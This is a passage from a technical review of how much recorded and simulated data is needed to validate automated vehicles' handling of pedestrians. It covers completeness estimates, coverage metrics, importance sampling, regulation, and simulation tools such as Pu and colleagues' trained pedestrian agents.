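If the real dataset has more than S scenarios and no new type has turned up, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that no type with a probability of p_new or higher is missing. In one of Hauer and colleagues' examples, a developer has 50,000 motorway scenarios of 45 types and wants 99 per cent confidence. With p_new set at 0.0001, the developer needs 46,561 scenarios and can stop collecting. At 0.00001, the requirement rises to 512,982, so the developer has to continue.

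Hauer and colleagues ran the method on four sets of scenario shares. They invented three and based the fourth, a city set with six scenario types, on data from the US Department of Transportation. The table gives the number of scenarios needed for 95 per cent confidence.

| p_new | Motorway, 15 types | Motorway, 45 types | City, 6 types | City, 30 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,991 | 3,001 | 3,063 | 46,007 |
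| 0.0001 | 29,966 | 30,312 | 29,988 | 47,876 |
| 0.00001 | 332,544 | 333,595 | 299,330 | 299,600 |

In most of the table, the requirement is about 3 divided by p_new, as the formula for missed types in the previous section predicts. The rarest type largely determines the requirement because the collector spends nearly all the time waiting for it. In the 45-type motorway set, the rarest known type has a share of 0.003, so the collector has usually seen every known type many times before a type with a share of 0.0001 appears. Making p_new ten times smaller therefore takes about ten times as much data.

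The two motorway figures in the bottom row are about 11 per cent too high. When one type is far rarer than all the others, the exact figure for 0.00001 is 299,572, however many other types there are. The excess must come from the simulation.

The 30-type city set behaves differently because 15 of its known types have shares between 0.0001 and 0.0005. At a p_new of 0.001, the imaginary type is no longer the rarest, and the known types determine the requirement. If k types are equally rare, each with probability p, the number of scenarios needed is about:

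S ≈ ln(k / 0.05) / p

One type with a probability of 0.0001 needs about 30,000 scenarios. Five such types need about 46,000, almost exactly the simulated figure for the city set, and twenty need about 60,000. The number of scenarios needed therefore depends much more on how rare the types are than on how many rare types there are.

### Why finer categories need more data

Hauer and colleagues concluded that the number of known types hardly affects the result. In their 2025 motorway study, Roßberg and colleagues found that the number does affect the result when they applied the same method to catalogues their neural network had built from the highD recordings.

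| p_new | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 0.0001 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 0.00001 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The two studies agree once the rarity of the categories is taken into account. Splitting the same recordings into more categories leaves fewer scenarios in each, so some categories become rarer than the imaginary type, whose probability is p_new, and appear last. When p_new is 0.00001, the imaginary type is again the rarest and the number of categories makes no difference. Hauer and colleagues' 15-type and 45-type motorway sets gave the same result because neither had a type with a probability below 0.003. Their 30-type city set shows the effect that Roßberg and colleagues describe.

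The figures also depend on very few recordings. Roßberg and colleagues trained their network on 9,841 scenarios, so a category with a single scenario would have an estimated probability of about 0.0001 and need about 29,500 scenarios. This is close to the 29,986 in the table, which suggests that the requirement for 128 categories comes from categories with only one or two training scenarios. When a category has only one, its true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.000003 to 0.0006, and the requirement anywhere from about 5,000 scenarios to more than a million.

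Roßberg and colleagues call their results approximations because they had to limit the number of simulations. The standard deviation is 5,552 for 128 categories and 6,179 for 253, so the difference between those two catalogues could be chance. The jump from 3,853 to 29,986 is much too large to be chance. The calculation also applies only to their balanced selection of scenarios, not to ordinary motorway traffic.

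A developer can make a dataset look complete by using broad categories. Roßberg and colleagues see a strong interest in keeping the number of categories low, because fewer categories require less data, but warn that this risks grouping dissimilar scenarios together. A few recordings are enough to fill a category called "pedestrian crosses the road", even if none of them shows a child running out at night.

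### What a completeness claim assumes

Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the recorded scenarios are independent, which scenarios from a single intersection often are not. The tester also has to choose p_new, and the paper gives no rule for choosing it. The choice matters a great deal in service, because a fleet that goes through a million scenarios a day would meet a scenario type with a probability of 0.00001 about ten times a day.

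The method also assumes that the data come from everywhere the vehicle will drive. Hauer and colleagues point out that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenario types that are common in the mountains. Chen and colleagues' 2,973 pedestrian encounters in Ann Arbor almost reach the 3,000 needed for a p_new of 0.001, but they all come from one crossing without traffic lights, with university buses as the vehicles. Another 30,000 encounters there would support a stronger claim only about that crossing.

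A completeness claim about all traffic can also hide a gap in the pedestrian data. At Bendplatz, 33 of the 402 vehicle and pedestrian scenarios involved a pedestrian. In such a mixture, a type of pedestrian encounter that makes up 0.1 per cent of all scenarios makes up 1.2 per cent of the pedestrian ones. A developer could collect 3,000 mixed scenarios, correctly claim completeness at 0.001, and still have missed several types of pedestrian encounter that each make up 1 per cent of the pedestrian scenarios. It is better to calculate the requirement for pedestrian encounters separately.

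Recording that much data would take a long time but is not impossible. The inD dataset contains 10 hours of film, and 28 per cent of its road users were recorded at the Bendplatz intersection. If the same share of the film comes from there, the intersection yielded about 12 pedestrian scenarios an hour. At that rate, 3,000 scenarios would take about 250 hours, or 750 drone flights, and 30,000 would take 2,500 hours.

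Cars on ordinary trips would need far longer. The British and French part of UDRIVE yielded 69 usable crossings in 6,759 daylight hours, and at that rate 3,000 would take almost 300,000 hours. The difference is more than a thousandfold, though the comparison is rough because the two studies selected their encounters differently. Filming busy places is a much quicker way to find rare types of pedestrian behaviour, even though it distorts their frequencies.

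### Coverage of tags, time and road users

A developer can check how much of a known list the data contain, instead of estimating what is still unseen. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, proposed four such measures and tried them on highD. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the ego vehicle, assumed it could detect others within 100 metres, and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as a cut-in or a slower vehicle ahead.

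Their first measure compares the scenarios with the ODD. The developer describes the ODD with tags, for example "truck" or "vehicle in the lane to the left", and counts how many scenarios of each category carry each tag:

tag coverage = sum of min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

N is the count for one combination of tag and category, and n is the number of examples the developer wants for each. Taking the minimum stops a surplus in one combination from making up for a shortage in another. highD had at least ten examples of each of the 180 combinations of 18 tags and ten categories, so coverage was 100 per cent for n = 10. For n = 100, the published counts give about 97 per cent. The shortages are mostly in lane changes by the ego vehicle. For instance, only 12 lane changes with a vehicle behind also had another vehicle moving to the right.

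The other three measures compare the scenarios with the recordings:

- **Time:** the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. In highD, this was about 75 per cent.
- **Road users:** the share of relevant road users who play a main part in at least one scenario. The developer decides who is relevant, for example everyone who comes within 10 metres of the ego vehicle.
- **Road users over time:** the share of the time for which relevant road users play a main part, averaged over all of them.

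The missing quarter of the recorded time is less worrying than it sounds, because in those moments no other vehicle was nearby or none was doing anything that fitted the ten categories. De Gelder and colleagues calculate that adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise time coverage to 100 per cent. A developer could easily inflate the figure in the same way, since a category as broad as "driving on a motorway" would also reach 100 per cent but describe nothing useful.

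The measures for road users are harder to satisfy this way. For vehicles ahead of the ego vehicle in the same lane, coverage was complete within 10 metres but not within 15, because in a traffic jam the second car ahead can be within 15 metres and the categories include only the first. Coverage was much lower for neighbouring lanes and for vehicles behind. A similar gap would occur at a crossing if the scenario described an adult but not the child walking behind them.

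highD contains only cars and trucks on motorways, so the results show nothing about pedestrians, and tag coverage would hardly register their absence. Adding a "pedestrian" tag with no examples would lower it from 100 per cent to 95 per cent for n = 10, because 180 of 190 combinations would still be full. Leaving the tag out would keep it at 100 per cent. A developer whose ODD includes city streets should therefore report pedestrian coverage on its own.

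The measure for road users is more informative. Weber and colleagues' scenarios cover about 4 per cent of the pedestrians filmed at Bendplatz, if every one of them counts as relevant. Most of the others probably never came near a moving car, so a stricter definition of "relevant" would give a higher figure. But someone who stopped half a metre short of a car's path would be relevant under almost any definition, and the measure would show that the filter had removed them.

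De Gelder and colleagues warn that false detections can raise coverage, since the measures only check whether a scenario is present and not whether it is real. Unlike Hauer and Roßberg, they use "completeness" to mean that the data have no missing details, such as the track of a road user the sensors lost. A dataset can therefore have full coverage and still be incomplete because it lacks the track of a relevant person.

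### How precisely the data describe each type

Even when testers have found every type of scenario, they may not have tried enough versions of each one, a question Hauer and colleagues deliberately leave open. To answer it, a developer needs to know how often each combination of values, such as a vehicle speed, a walking speed and a gap, occurs within a type.

Here too, the developer can ask whether more data would change the answer. De Gelder and colleagues refer to an earlier criterion based on the mean integrated squared error, which measures the expected distance between the estimated distribution f̂ and the true distribution f:

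error = expected value of ∫ (f̂(x) − f(x))² dx

Nobody knows the true distribution, so the developer must estimate the error from the data as well. For kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every recorded value, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−4/(4 + d)), where n is the number of recordings and d is the number of parameters. Reducing the error to a tenth takes about 18 times as much data with one parameter, 56 times with three and more than 300 times with six.

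For a three-parameter crossing, 33 recordings would give an error about four times as large as 369 recordings, if the two distributions were equally smooth. Splitting the 33 recordings into several types would increase the error further.

De Gelder and colleagues object that the criterion never reaches 100 per cent, so a developer has to decide what error is acceptable. It also gives little weight to rare values, even though testers care most about cases such as a pedestrian stepping out with a one-second gap. Few pedestrians do this, so the true distribution is close to zero there, and even a badly wrong estimate of that part adds almost nothing to the total error.

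### Why full coverage does not give a crash rate

Suppose a developer has covered every category. Zhao and colleagues argue that the remaining risk is still unknown, because coverage measures which situations the developer has tried and not how often the vehicle will fail on the road. To get from one to the other, the tester has to add up the failure rate of each type, weighted by its share of real traffic:

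failure rate = f₁ × s₁ + f₂ × s₂ + … + fₖ × sₖ

Here f is the share of tests of a type in which the vehicle fails, and s is the type's share of all scenarios. Scarce pedestrian data make s very uncertain. If one of 33 recorded encounters involved a wheelchair user, the true share could be from about 0.1 to 16 per cent. The contribution of such encounters to the failure rate would be uncertain by a factor of about 200, even if the tester knew exactly how often the vehicle failed in them. Testing dangerous cases more often and weighting the results reduces the number of tests needed, but testers still need road data to set the weights.

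Zhao and colleagues also question whether scenario tests always find faults better than ordinary driving. A made-up example based on their model shows when each works better. A developer can run 1,000 tests, and either draws them at random from real traffic or divides them equally among 20 scenario types.

| Fault | Chance of missing it in 1,000 random scenarios | Chance of missing it with 50 tests per type |
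|---|---|---|
| 10% of encounters with a pedestrian behind a van, a type that makes up 1% of traffic | 37% | 0.5% |
| 1% of car-following scenarios, a type that makes up 35% of traffic | 3% | 61% |

Equal testing finds the fault in the rare pedestrian type much more reliably, because random driving produces only about ten such encounters. Random driving produces about 350 car-following encounters, so it finds the car-following fault more reliably. That fault also causes more failures on the road, 3.5 per thousand scenarios compared with 1 per thousand for the pedestrian fault. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix many such faults and barely improve safety.

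A second objection, made by Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, is that coverage only makes sense if passing a test is evidence of how the software will behave in similar situations. They tested eight open driving programs to see whether a program that passes a difficult case also passes easier ones, and whether a program that completes a manoeuvre from one starting point also completes it from every point along the way. Most of the eight lacked these properties.

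If a vehicle might stop for a pedestrian who steps out two seconds ahead but hit one who steps out three seconds ahead, the developer can't assume it would pass similar tests just because it passed one. The developer would have to test many more variations of each recording, and collecting more recordings wouldn't solve the problem.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Neither the main international standards nor the current rules use any of these calculations to set a required amount of data. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to recognise a pedestrian. Under this standard, developers set their own acceptance criteria and validation targets, so the amount of driving depends on the target they choose.

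In the ISO 3450x series on scenarios, ISO 34502 sets out a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation, ISO 34503 a way to describe an ODD, and ISO 34504 a way to categorise scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues suggest taking the tags for their coverage measure from ISO 34504. But they let the developer decide how many examples are required, and say that research still has to establish suitable thresholds.

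The European Union is the most specific about pedestrians. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. It includes these requirements for city and country roads:

| Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian in clear view, crossing at up to 5 km/h | The vehicle avoids a collision at speeds up to 60 km/h |
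| Cyclist in clear view, crossing at up to 15 km/h | The vehicle avoids a collision at speeds up to 60 km/h |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hidden by an obstacle | The vehicle reduces its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h |

The limit of 5 kilometres per hour is close to the average walking speeds that Petersson and colleagues measured in ordinary traffic, but well below the average of about 7 in the German crashes they studied. For faster pedestrians, the manufacturer may let the vehicle reduce the severity of a collision it can no longer avoid, but only after showing that this makes people safer. The rule for hidden pedestrians is even weaker, since a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour could comply and still hit someone at 30. Something blocked the driver's view in 31 per cent of the SHRP 2 pedestrian events.

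The performance and scenario requirements in the Regulation set no minimum number of kilometres, recordings or pedestrian encounters. Manufacturers have to support the values they use in test scenarios with evidence, such as data collection campaigns, crash data and studies of realistic driving. For critical scenarios, those values should not be limited to what existing databases contain. This rule is sensible for pedestrian tests, because a manufacturer who relied on Bendplatz would otherwise never test a pedestrian in the dark.

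A footnote suggests a safety target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours. Showing this with driving data alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million kilometres at an average of 30 kilometres per hour. A thousand vehicles driving day and night would need more than three years. The Commission does not ask for this, and manufacturers may use other measures and methods.

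The EU amended the Regulation in March 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment removed the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking a manufacturer can have approved. The 2022 text calls for special attention to children and prams in car parks, but again does not specify how many recorded encounters would be enough to demonstrate it.

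The UN adopted two sets of rules with different legal status on 24 June 2026. The first is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries write into their own law. Canada, for example, is expected to update its vehicle standards in the coming years, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026). The second is a UN Regulation, with the draft number 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. A notification dated 30 July gives those countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, the Regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026.

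Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft global rules, describes an approach based on safety assurance rather than explicit performance figures. Manufacturers must run a safety management system for the whole life of the vehicle, with regular independent audits. Japan's representative gave a similar account in the session reports on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Both sets of rules rely more on this system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

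Under this approach, manufacturers decide how much data they need and justify it to the approval authority. A fixed number would be a poor substitute, because 30,000 scenarios can cover very different things depending on where they were recorded and how finely they were sorted. But without one, the authority has no common measure for comparing manufacturers. China's representative said in January 2026 that China's regulation would build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions. In September, the UN working group was still reviewing a guidance document on how to interpret the rules.

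## Can simulation supply the pedestrian encounters that recordings lack?

A simulator can produce far more pedestrian encounters than instrumented cars could realistically record. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated 198,157 encounters between a turning car and a pedestrian in about 812 hours of computing. At the rate UDRIVE recorded usable crossings, instrumented cars would need about 19 million daylight hours to collect as many.

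Simulated encounters can reveal faults in a vehicle's software. But to estimate how often the vehicle would hit a pedestrian, a developer also needs to know what pedestrians do and how often, and most of that information still comes from recordings.

### Why most driving data carry little information

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the main obstacle to safe automated driving is the rarity of safety-critical events. Most driving data contain almost no information about such events, and the rarer the events, the more data are needed. Liu and Feng distinguish this from the older "curse of dimensionality", which also affects driving and makes the need for data grow with the number of variables, such as the weather, the road layout and the behaviour of every road user.

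They prove a theorem about training neural networks. During training, each example produces a small correction to the network's settings, and the training program averages the corrections over many examples. The theorem supposes that the corrections from ordinary driving cancel out on average, so that only safety-critical examples push the network in a consistent direction. The program can then either average all the corrections or count those from ordinary driving as zero. Liu and Feng show that:

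- both averages are correct in the long run;
- the second is never noisier than the first;
- if the squared size of a correction does not depend on whether the example is safety-critical, the variance of the first average is at least 1/ρ times that of the second, where ρ is the share of safety-critical examples.

If one example in a million is safety-critical, a program that averages over all examples needs at least a million times as many as one that averages over only the safety-critical ones to reach the same precision.

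The third result depends heavily on its assumption, which Liu and Feng expect to hold mainly at the start of training, when the network's settings are still random. The assumption is less plausible later, because a network that already handles ordinary traffic needs little correction there. If ordinary examples produced no corrections, the two averages would be identical, and leaving those examples out would save computing time without reducing noise.

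Someone also has to decide which examples are safety-critical. The network has to learn from near misses as well as crashes. Even a crash recording may include many uneventful seconds before the danger begins.

Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* (May 2026) describes another source of noise. Drivers often have several safe options, but a recording shows only the one they chose. When a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb, one driver may stop and another may slow down slightly, and both may be right. A network needs many examples to learn that either is acceptable, and for rare situations it has only a few.

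### Sampling dangerous encounters more often

Rarity causes the same difficulty in testing. If a vehicle fails in a share p of encounters and a tester simulates N encounters drawn from ordinary traffic, the standard error of the estimated failure rate, relative to the rate itself, is about:

√((1 − p) / (N × p))

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) use this formula to explain why ordinary sampling is slow. To estimate a failure rate of one in a million with a standard error of 10 per cent of that rate, a tester needs about 100 million simulated encounters, which would contain about 100 failures.

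Importance sampling reduces this number. The tester draws encounters from an altered distribution in which dangerous ones are more common, then gives each failure a weight to correct for the change:

weight = probability of the encounter in ordinary traffic / probability of the encounter in the altered distribution

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of simulations. If the altered distribution makes one encounter in 100 a failure and all failures have equal weights, each weight is 1/10,000. A run of 10,000 simulations then contains about 100 failures, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one in a million. The standard error is again about 10 per cent, with a ten-thousandth as many simulations.

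Weights are rarely equal in practice. In the made-up example below, the true failure rate is still one in a million and one simulation in 100 still fails, but there are two kinds of failure. Half of the real failures involve a pedestrian who stops halfway across the road, which seldom happens in simulations drawn from the altered distribution.

| Kind of failure | Share of simulations | Weight | Real failures per million encounters |
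|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out late | 0.99% | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
| Pedestrian stops halfway | 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.5 |

With 10,000 simulations, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the failures involves a pedestrian who stops halfway. The tester would then report half the true rate. The calculated standard error would still be about 10 per cent, because the failures that did occur have equal weights. The real standard error is about 50 per cent, and reducing it to 10 per cent would take about 250,000 simulations. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) warns that rarity can make testers underestimate the failure rate, and that this error is extremely hard to detect.

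The ideal altered distribution would contain only failures, in the proportions in which they occur on the road, but nobody can construct it without already knowing the answer. O'Kelly and colleagues approximated it by repeatedly simulating a batch of traffic, picking out the most dangerous cases (usually between 1 and 20 per cent of the batch) and shifting the distribution towards them. They measured danger by the smallest time to collision in each run.

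On a simulated motorway, this method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling, a useful gain but far smaller than the factor of 10,000 in the textbook case. The method also ranks the dangerous events by how likely they are in ordinary traffic, so engineers can fix the most likely ones first.

Importance sampling becomes less effective as the number of variables grows. Liu and Feng note that the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with that number, so most tests of this kind cover short scenes with few road users. Suppose a simulated pedestrian's acceleration changes in two directions every 0.4 seconds for two seconds, which makes ten variables. A tester could provoke more failures by doubling the standard deviation of each. If all ten follow independent bell curves, the weights become so uneven that 10,000 simulations estimate an average over all encounters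 only about as precisely as 160 ordinary ones. A ten-second scene has 50 variables, and the 10,000 simulations are then equivalent to less than one ordinary simulation. Shifting the distribution towards known failures works better than widening it blindly, but it also becomes harder as variables are added.

### The Michigan tests

Researchers at the University of Michigan developed much of this approach for vehicles. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) alters the statistical distributions of real lane changes to make risky ones more frequent, then converts the results back into an estimate for ordinary driving. A program searches for the best alteration, which the team had previously chosen by hand. In the group's car-following simulations, importance sampling made tests 300 to 100,000 times shorter.

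*Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (2019) presents a related method that scores each scenario by combining its difficulty with its frequency. A pedestrian who appears one second ahead of the car is very difficult to avoid but rare, while one who appears four seconds ahead is easier to avoid and more common. Using both measures keeps testers from spending all their time on events that almost never happen.

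Chen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the lane-change study, extended the Michigan research to pedestrians but did not use importance sampling. Their model, fitted to 2,973 crossings, could supply the probabilities needed to calculate the weights, so adding importance sampling would be a natural next step.

The simulated driving strategy also made collisions unlikely by design. It calculates how long the vehicle should brake so that it arrives just as the pedestrian finishes the 9-metre crossing. The calculation assumes that the pedestrian keeps a constant speed, and every simulated pedestrian did.

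For example, suppose a pedestrian walking at 1 metre per second sets off when the vehicle is 30 metres away and travelling at 5 metres per second. Under Chen and colleagues' formulas, the vehicle brakes gently, at about 0.4 metres per second squared, for 7.7 seconds and then coasts, reaching the crossing after nine seconds, as the pedestrian steps off it. For a pedestrian slightly slower than 0.98 metres per second, the formula for the braking time has no solution. An importance sampler would concentrate on these slow walkers, and a test with them would be much more informative than 50 ordinary encounters.

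The best-known Michigan work is on dense reinforcement learning, a method published in *Nature* in 2023. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), a real automated car drove on an urban test track in Ann Arbor and a motorway track in Ypsilanti, surrounded by virtual vehicles. The researchers trained these vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres. They removed from the training data the long stretches in which everyone behaved as expected and kept the moments that demanded action, such as a driver running a red light. Liu and Feng both worked on the study, which follows the same reasoning as their theorem.

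The method cut the required test miles by 99.99 per cent, or a factor of 10,000, although the article's headline gives a factor of one thousand for time and cost. The same cut would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 300 million miles without a death to 30,000. But the virtual road users described in the article are vehicles. A pedestrian can stop, turn round or step back within a second, so the result does not show that simulated pedestrians trained in this way would behave believably.

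### Searching for the pedestrian who causes a collision

Developers can create harder pedestrian encounters by varying the speeds and timings in a recorded crossing, or by reconstructing a collision and changing its details. A reconstructed collision is certain to be relevant, but it includes only what investigators could work out afterwards.

Simulation can also let a program search for pedestrian behavior that leads to a collision. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes such a search at a simulated crosswalk. The program could change the pedestrian's acceleration and add errors to the vehicle's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. It looked for a short rule for these changes that would cause a collision, written in a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. An engineer can read such a rule and see what went wrong.

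In two versions of the crosswalk test, the rules caused a failure in every run, about ten times the rate for importance sampling with doubled standard deviations. The failures were also much more likely under the assumed distribution. But in one version, the best rule made the pedestrian accelerate into the road and hit the car just as it passed the crosswalk. Few drivers could avoid someone who does that, so a developer would learn little from the failure. Someone has to check whether a careful driver could have prevented each collision before treating it as a fault.

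Programs that reward a simulated pedestrian for being hit have the same weakness. Pu and colleagues left one such program, "Suicidal Pedestrian", out of their numerical comparison because it is adversarial by design. They wanted pedestrians who try to avoid a collision, as real pedestrians do.

### Pedestrians trained on 336 conflicts

Pu and colleagues began with 336 conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians that a drone had filmed at urban intersections. The recordings contain 9,443 time steps of 0.1 seconds, or about 16 minutes of behaviour.

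They selected conflicts using a version of time to collision that follows the curved path of a turning car, with a limit of 5 seconds. They rejected post-encroachment time because it cannot be calculated when a pedestrian retreats to the kerb and never crosses the car's path. The filter at Bendplatz loses some near misses for a similar reason. In the simulated data, a 1.2-second limit on post-encroachment time found 21 per cent fewer conflicts than a 2-second limit on the curved-path time to collision.

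The method has three stages:

1. **Learning from recordings.** One program controls the car and another the pedestrian. Each receives its own speed and its distance and speed relative to the other, and chooses an acceleration. The programs earn more reward the closer their speeds are to the recorded ones.
2. **Practising in simulation.** In the CARLA simulator, the built-in controls guide both road users until a collision is less than 5 seconds away, and then the trained programs take over. They lose points for a collision or an unrealistic speed and gain points for reaching their destination. The team kept adding recorded examples so that the programs would not lose what they had learned in the first stage.
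3. **Generating encounters.** The trained programs produced at least 20,000 encounters for each of eight situations, covering four crossing directions at two virtual intersections. In every one, the car was turning right.

To check the programs, the team kept 67 recorded conflicts out of training. The predicted positions were wrong by 7.2 centimetres on average, compared with 82 centimetres for the best of five other published methods that the team trained on the same data. Practice in simulation contributed little to the measured accuracy, since the error was already down to 7.8 centimetres after the first stage, when the programs learned from the recordings.

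Pu and colleagues also compared how severe the conflicts were, using the smallest time to collision in each. The quartiles were almost the same in both sets:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded conflicts | 1.43 s | 2.01 s | 2.85 s |
| Simulated conflicts | 1.41 s | 2.01 s | 2.83 s |

The agreement is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the recorded conflicts were also used for training. Pu and colleagues report a distance of 0.015 seconds between the two distributions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.025 to 0.090 seconds, which does not contain the estimate. This can happen when resampling adds noise to a distance that cannot be negative, but they do not explain it. The whole interval is still below the 0.1-second limit the team had set for treating the distributions as equivalent.

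In a further test, 51 people with a background in transport watched 12 short videos from above and rated how realistic each encounter was, on a scale of 1 to 5. Four videos showed recorded movements, four showed the trained programs, and four showed CARLA's built-in controls. After the team excluded seven people whose ratings looked inattentive or biased, the other 44 rated the trained programs 0.01 points below the recordings on average, and the built-in controls about 1.6 points below the recordings. This is good evidence that the trained programs' movements look natural from above, but the test used only four videos of each kind, and viewers can't judge from above whether a pedestrian's gaze or posture is realistic.

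CARLA's built-in pedestrians gave way in fewer than 20 per cent of cases, however fast or close the car was. The trained pedestrians gave way in more than 60 per cent of cases when the car was within 5 metres and moving faster than 2.5 metres per second. Tests with the built-in pedestrians are therefore likely to produce unrealistic encounters.

Even the trained programs are a poor guide to how often real collisions happen. At the end of training, they still collided in 8.3 per cent of simulated encounters. In Argoverse 2, about a quarter of vehicle-pedestrian interactions come within the same 5-second limit, and far fewer than 8.3 per cent of those can have ended in a collision.

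The starting conditions also differ from real traffic. The team gave each pedestrian a random initial speed between 1 and 4 metres per second. The fastest run at 14 kilometres per hour, about twice the average pedestrian speed in the German crashes that Petersson and colleagues studied. The minimum of 1 metre per second excludes the slow walkers for whom Chen and colleagues' braking formula has no solution.

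Pu and colleagues plan to add crowds, elderly and distracted pedestrians, rain, darkness and other types of intersection. They argue that 336 conflicts were enough to train on, because the results hardly improved beyond 200. This shows that more conflicts of the same kind would add little, but the 336 may still leave out important ways in which pedestrians behave.

### Mining fleets and generating video

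Companies with large fleets can search for rare situations in their own data before simulating anything. In May 2026 Mobileye, whose sensors recorded the pedestrians in Ann Arbor and UDRIVE, announced two tools for such searches. Mobileye reports in *Diagnosing the long tail* that more than 8 million vehicles upload data every day. The company argues in *Driving the long tail* that more data alone brings diminishing returns.

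The first tool, Meteor, searches millions of hours of driving for recurring failures. CBINEWS's *解析长尾挑战* (2026), a Chinese republication of the announcement, describes the process. Meteor finds a failure, such as an undetected obstacle, and proposes a cause, such as a low object that blends into the road. It then writes search queries to find similar scenes. If those scenes confirm the cause, Meteor selects examples for training. Failures involving partly hidden pedestrians are among those it is meant to find.

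The second tool, Genario, rebuilds a confirmed failure as a realistic synthetic scene and can vary the time of day, weather, visibility, road layout and position of an obstacle. Mobileye presents these scenes as a supplement to real driving data.

Varying recorded scenes in simulation is a sensible way to get more out of scarce recordings. A crossing filmed once in daylight can become many crossings at night or in rain, conditions that are rare or absent in UDRIVE and inD. But the simulated pedestrian may still cross exactly as the recorded one did, and people may walk differently in the rain. Meteor is also designed to ignore one-off events that are unlikely to recur, so a pedestrian behaviour that appeared only once would probably not become a target. Mobileye's announcement gives no measurements of how much the tools improve its systems.

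Tesla proposed another way to find rare events, which Liu and Feng call "shadow mode". The company would compare what its software would have done with what the human driver did, and collect the cases where they differ. This could find pedestrian encounters where the driver did not brake hard, which a hard-braking trigger would miss. Liu and Feng found no published details of how it works.

Waymo's newest simulator depends less on the company's own recordings. Waymo (2026) introduced a "world model", a program that generates camera images and lidar readings of a driving scene as it unfolds. It is built on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind. One simulation begins with a real event and continues with generated images as the Waymo vehicle evades a wrong-way car. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* mentions simulated encounters with elephants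 and tornadoes.

Simulation that generates images tests more of the vehicle than simulation that supplies only positions and speeds. The vehicle has to detect a generated pedestrian in the images before it can respond, so the test can reveal a failure to notice someone in dark clothing at night. However, realistic images do not ensure that the pedestrian reacts to the vehicle as a person would.

### What happens when a behaviour is missing from the data

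The main objection to simulated encounters is that their probabilities and behaviour come from the same scarce recordings they are meant to supplement. Importance sampling uses the probability of each encounter in ordinary traffic to calculate the weights. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their failure rate is meaningful only as far as the distribution of ordinary traffic can be estimated. They used plentiful US motorway recordings for their estimate, but a tester of pedestrian encounters may have only a few hundred examples.

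Suppose a developer builds a simulator from 336 recorded conflicts, and importance sampling gives a collision rate of one per million conflicts with a standard error of 10 per cent. If nobody in the recordings fell over while crossing, people who fall could account for up to 0.9 per cent of conflicts, by the formula for missed types. At that limit, if the vehicle hit one in 100 of them, they would add about 89 collisions per million conflicts, making the true rate about 90 times the estimate. Running more simulations would not reveal the error, because no simulated pedestrian falls.

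Liu and Feng raise a similar concern about behaviour that is in the data but very rare. When the probability of a dangerous action is around one in a million, even a tiny absolute error in the model can make the estimate many times too high or too low. The vehicle may become overcautious if the model makes dangerous behaviour too common, or fail unexpectedly if the model makes it too rare.

One reply to this objection is that a developer can find and fix a fault without knowing how often it matters. An engineer who thinks of a pedestrian falling can simulate that event thousands of times and report how often the vehicle fails. This reply is strong when the aim is to improve the vehicle rather than to estimate a collision rate, but engineers can test only the events they have thought of.

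Another reply is that a regulator may need only an upper limit on the failure rate, since a low limit could be sufficient for deciding that a vehicle is safe enough. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* refers to a method that guarantees such a limit under certain conditions, but considers it too restrictive for some practical uses. If the method calculates the limit from a model of traffic without falling pedestrians, the guarantee does not cover them.

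Waymo replies that its model has learned from much more than driving. According to the transport news site TTNews, a spokeswoman said that traditional simulators are constrained by the on-road data they collect, while the new one can explore situations that the fleet never observed. The extra knowledge comes from training Genie 3 on a very large and varied set of videos. These videos could plausibly teach a model how things look and move, since many of them show people falling over. They are much less likely to teach it how often people fall in front of a car, because people film and share unusual events more than ordinary ones.

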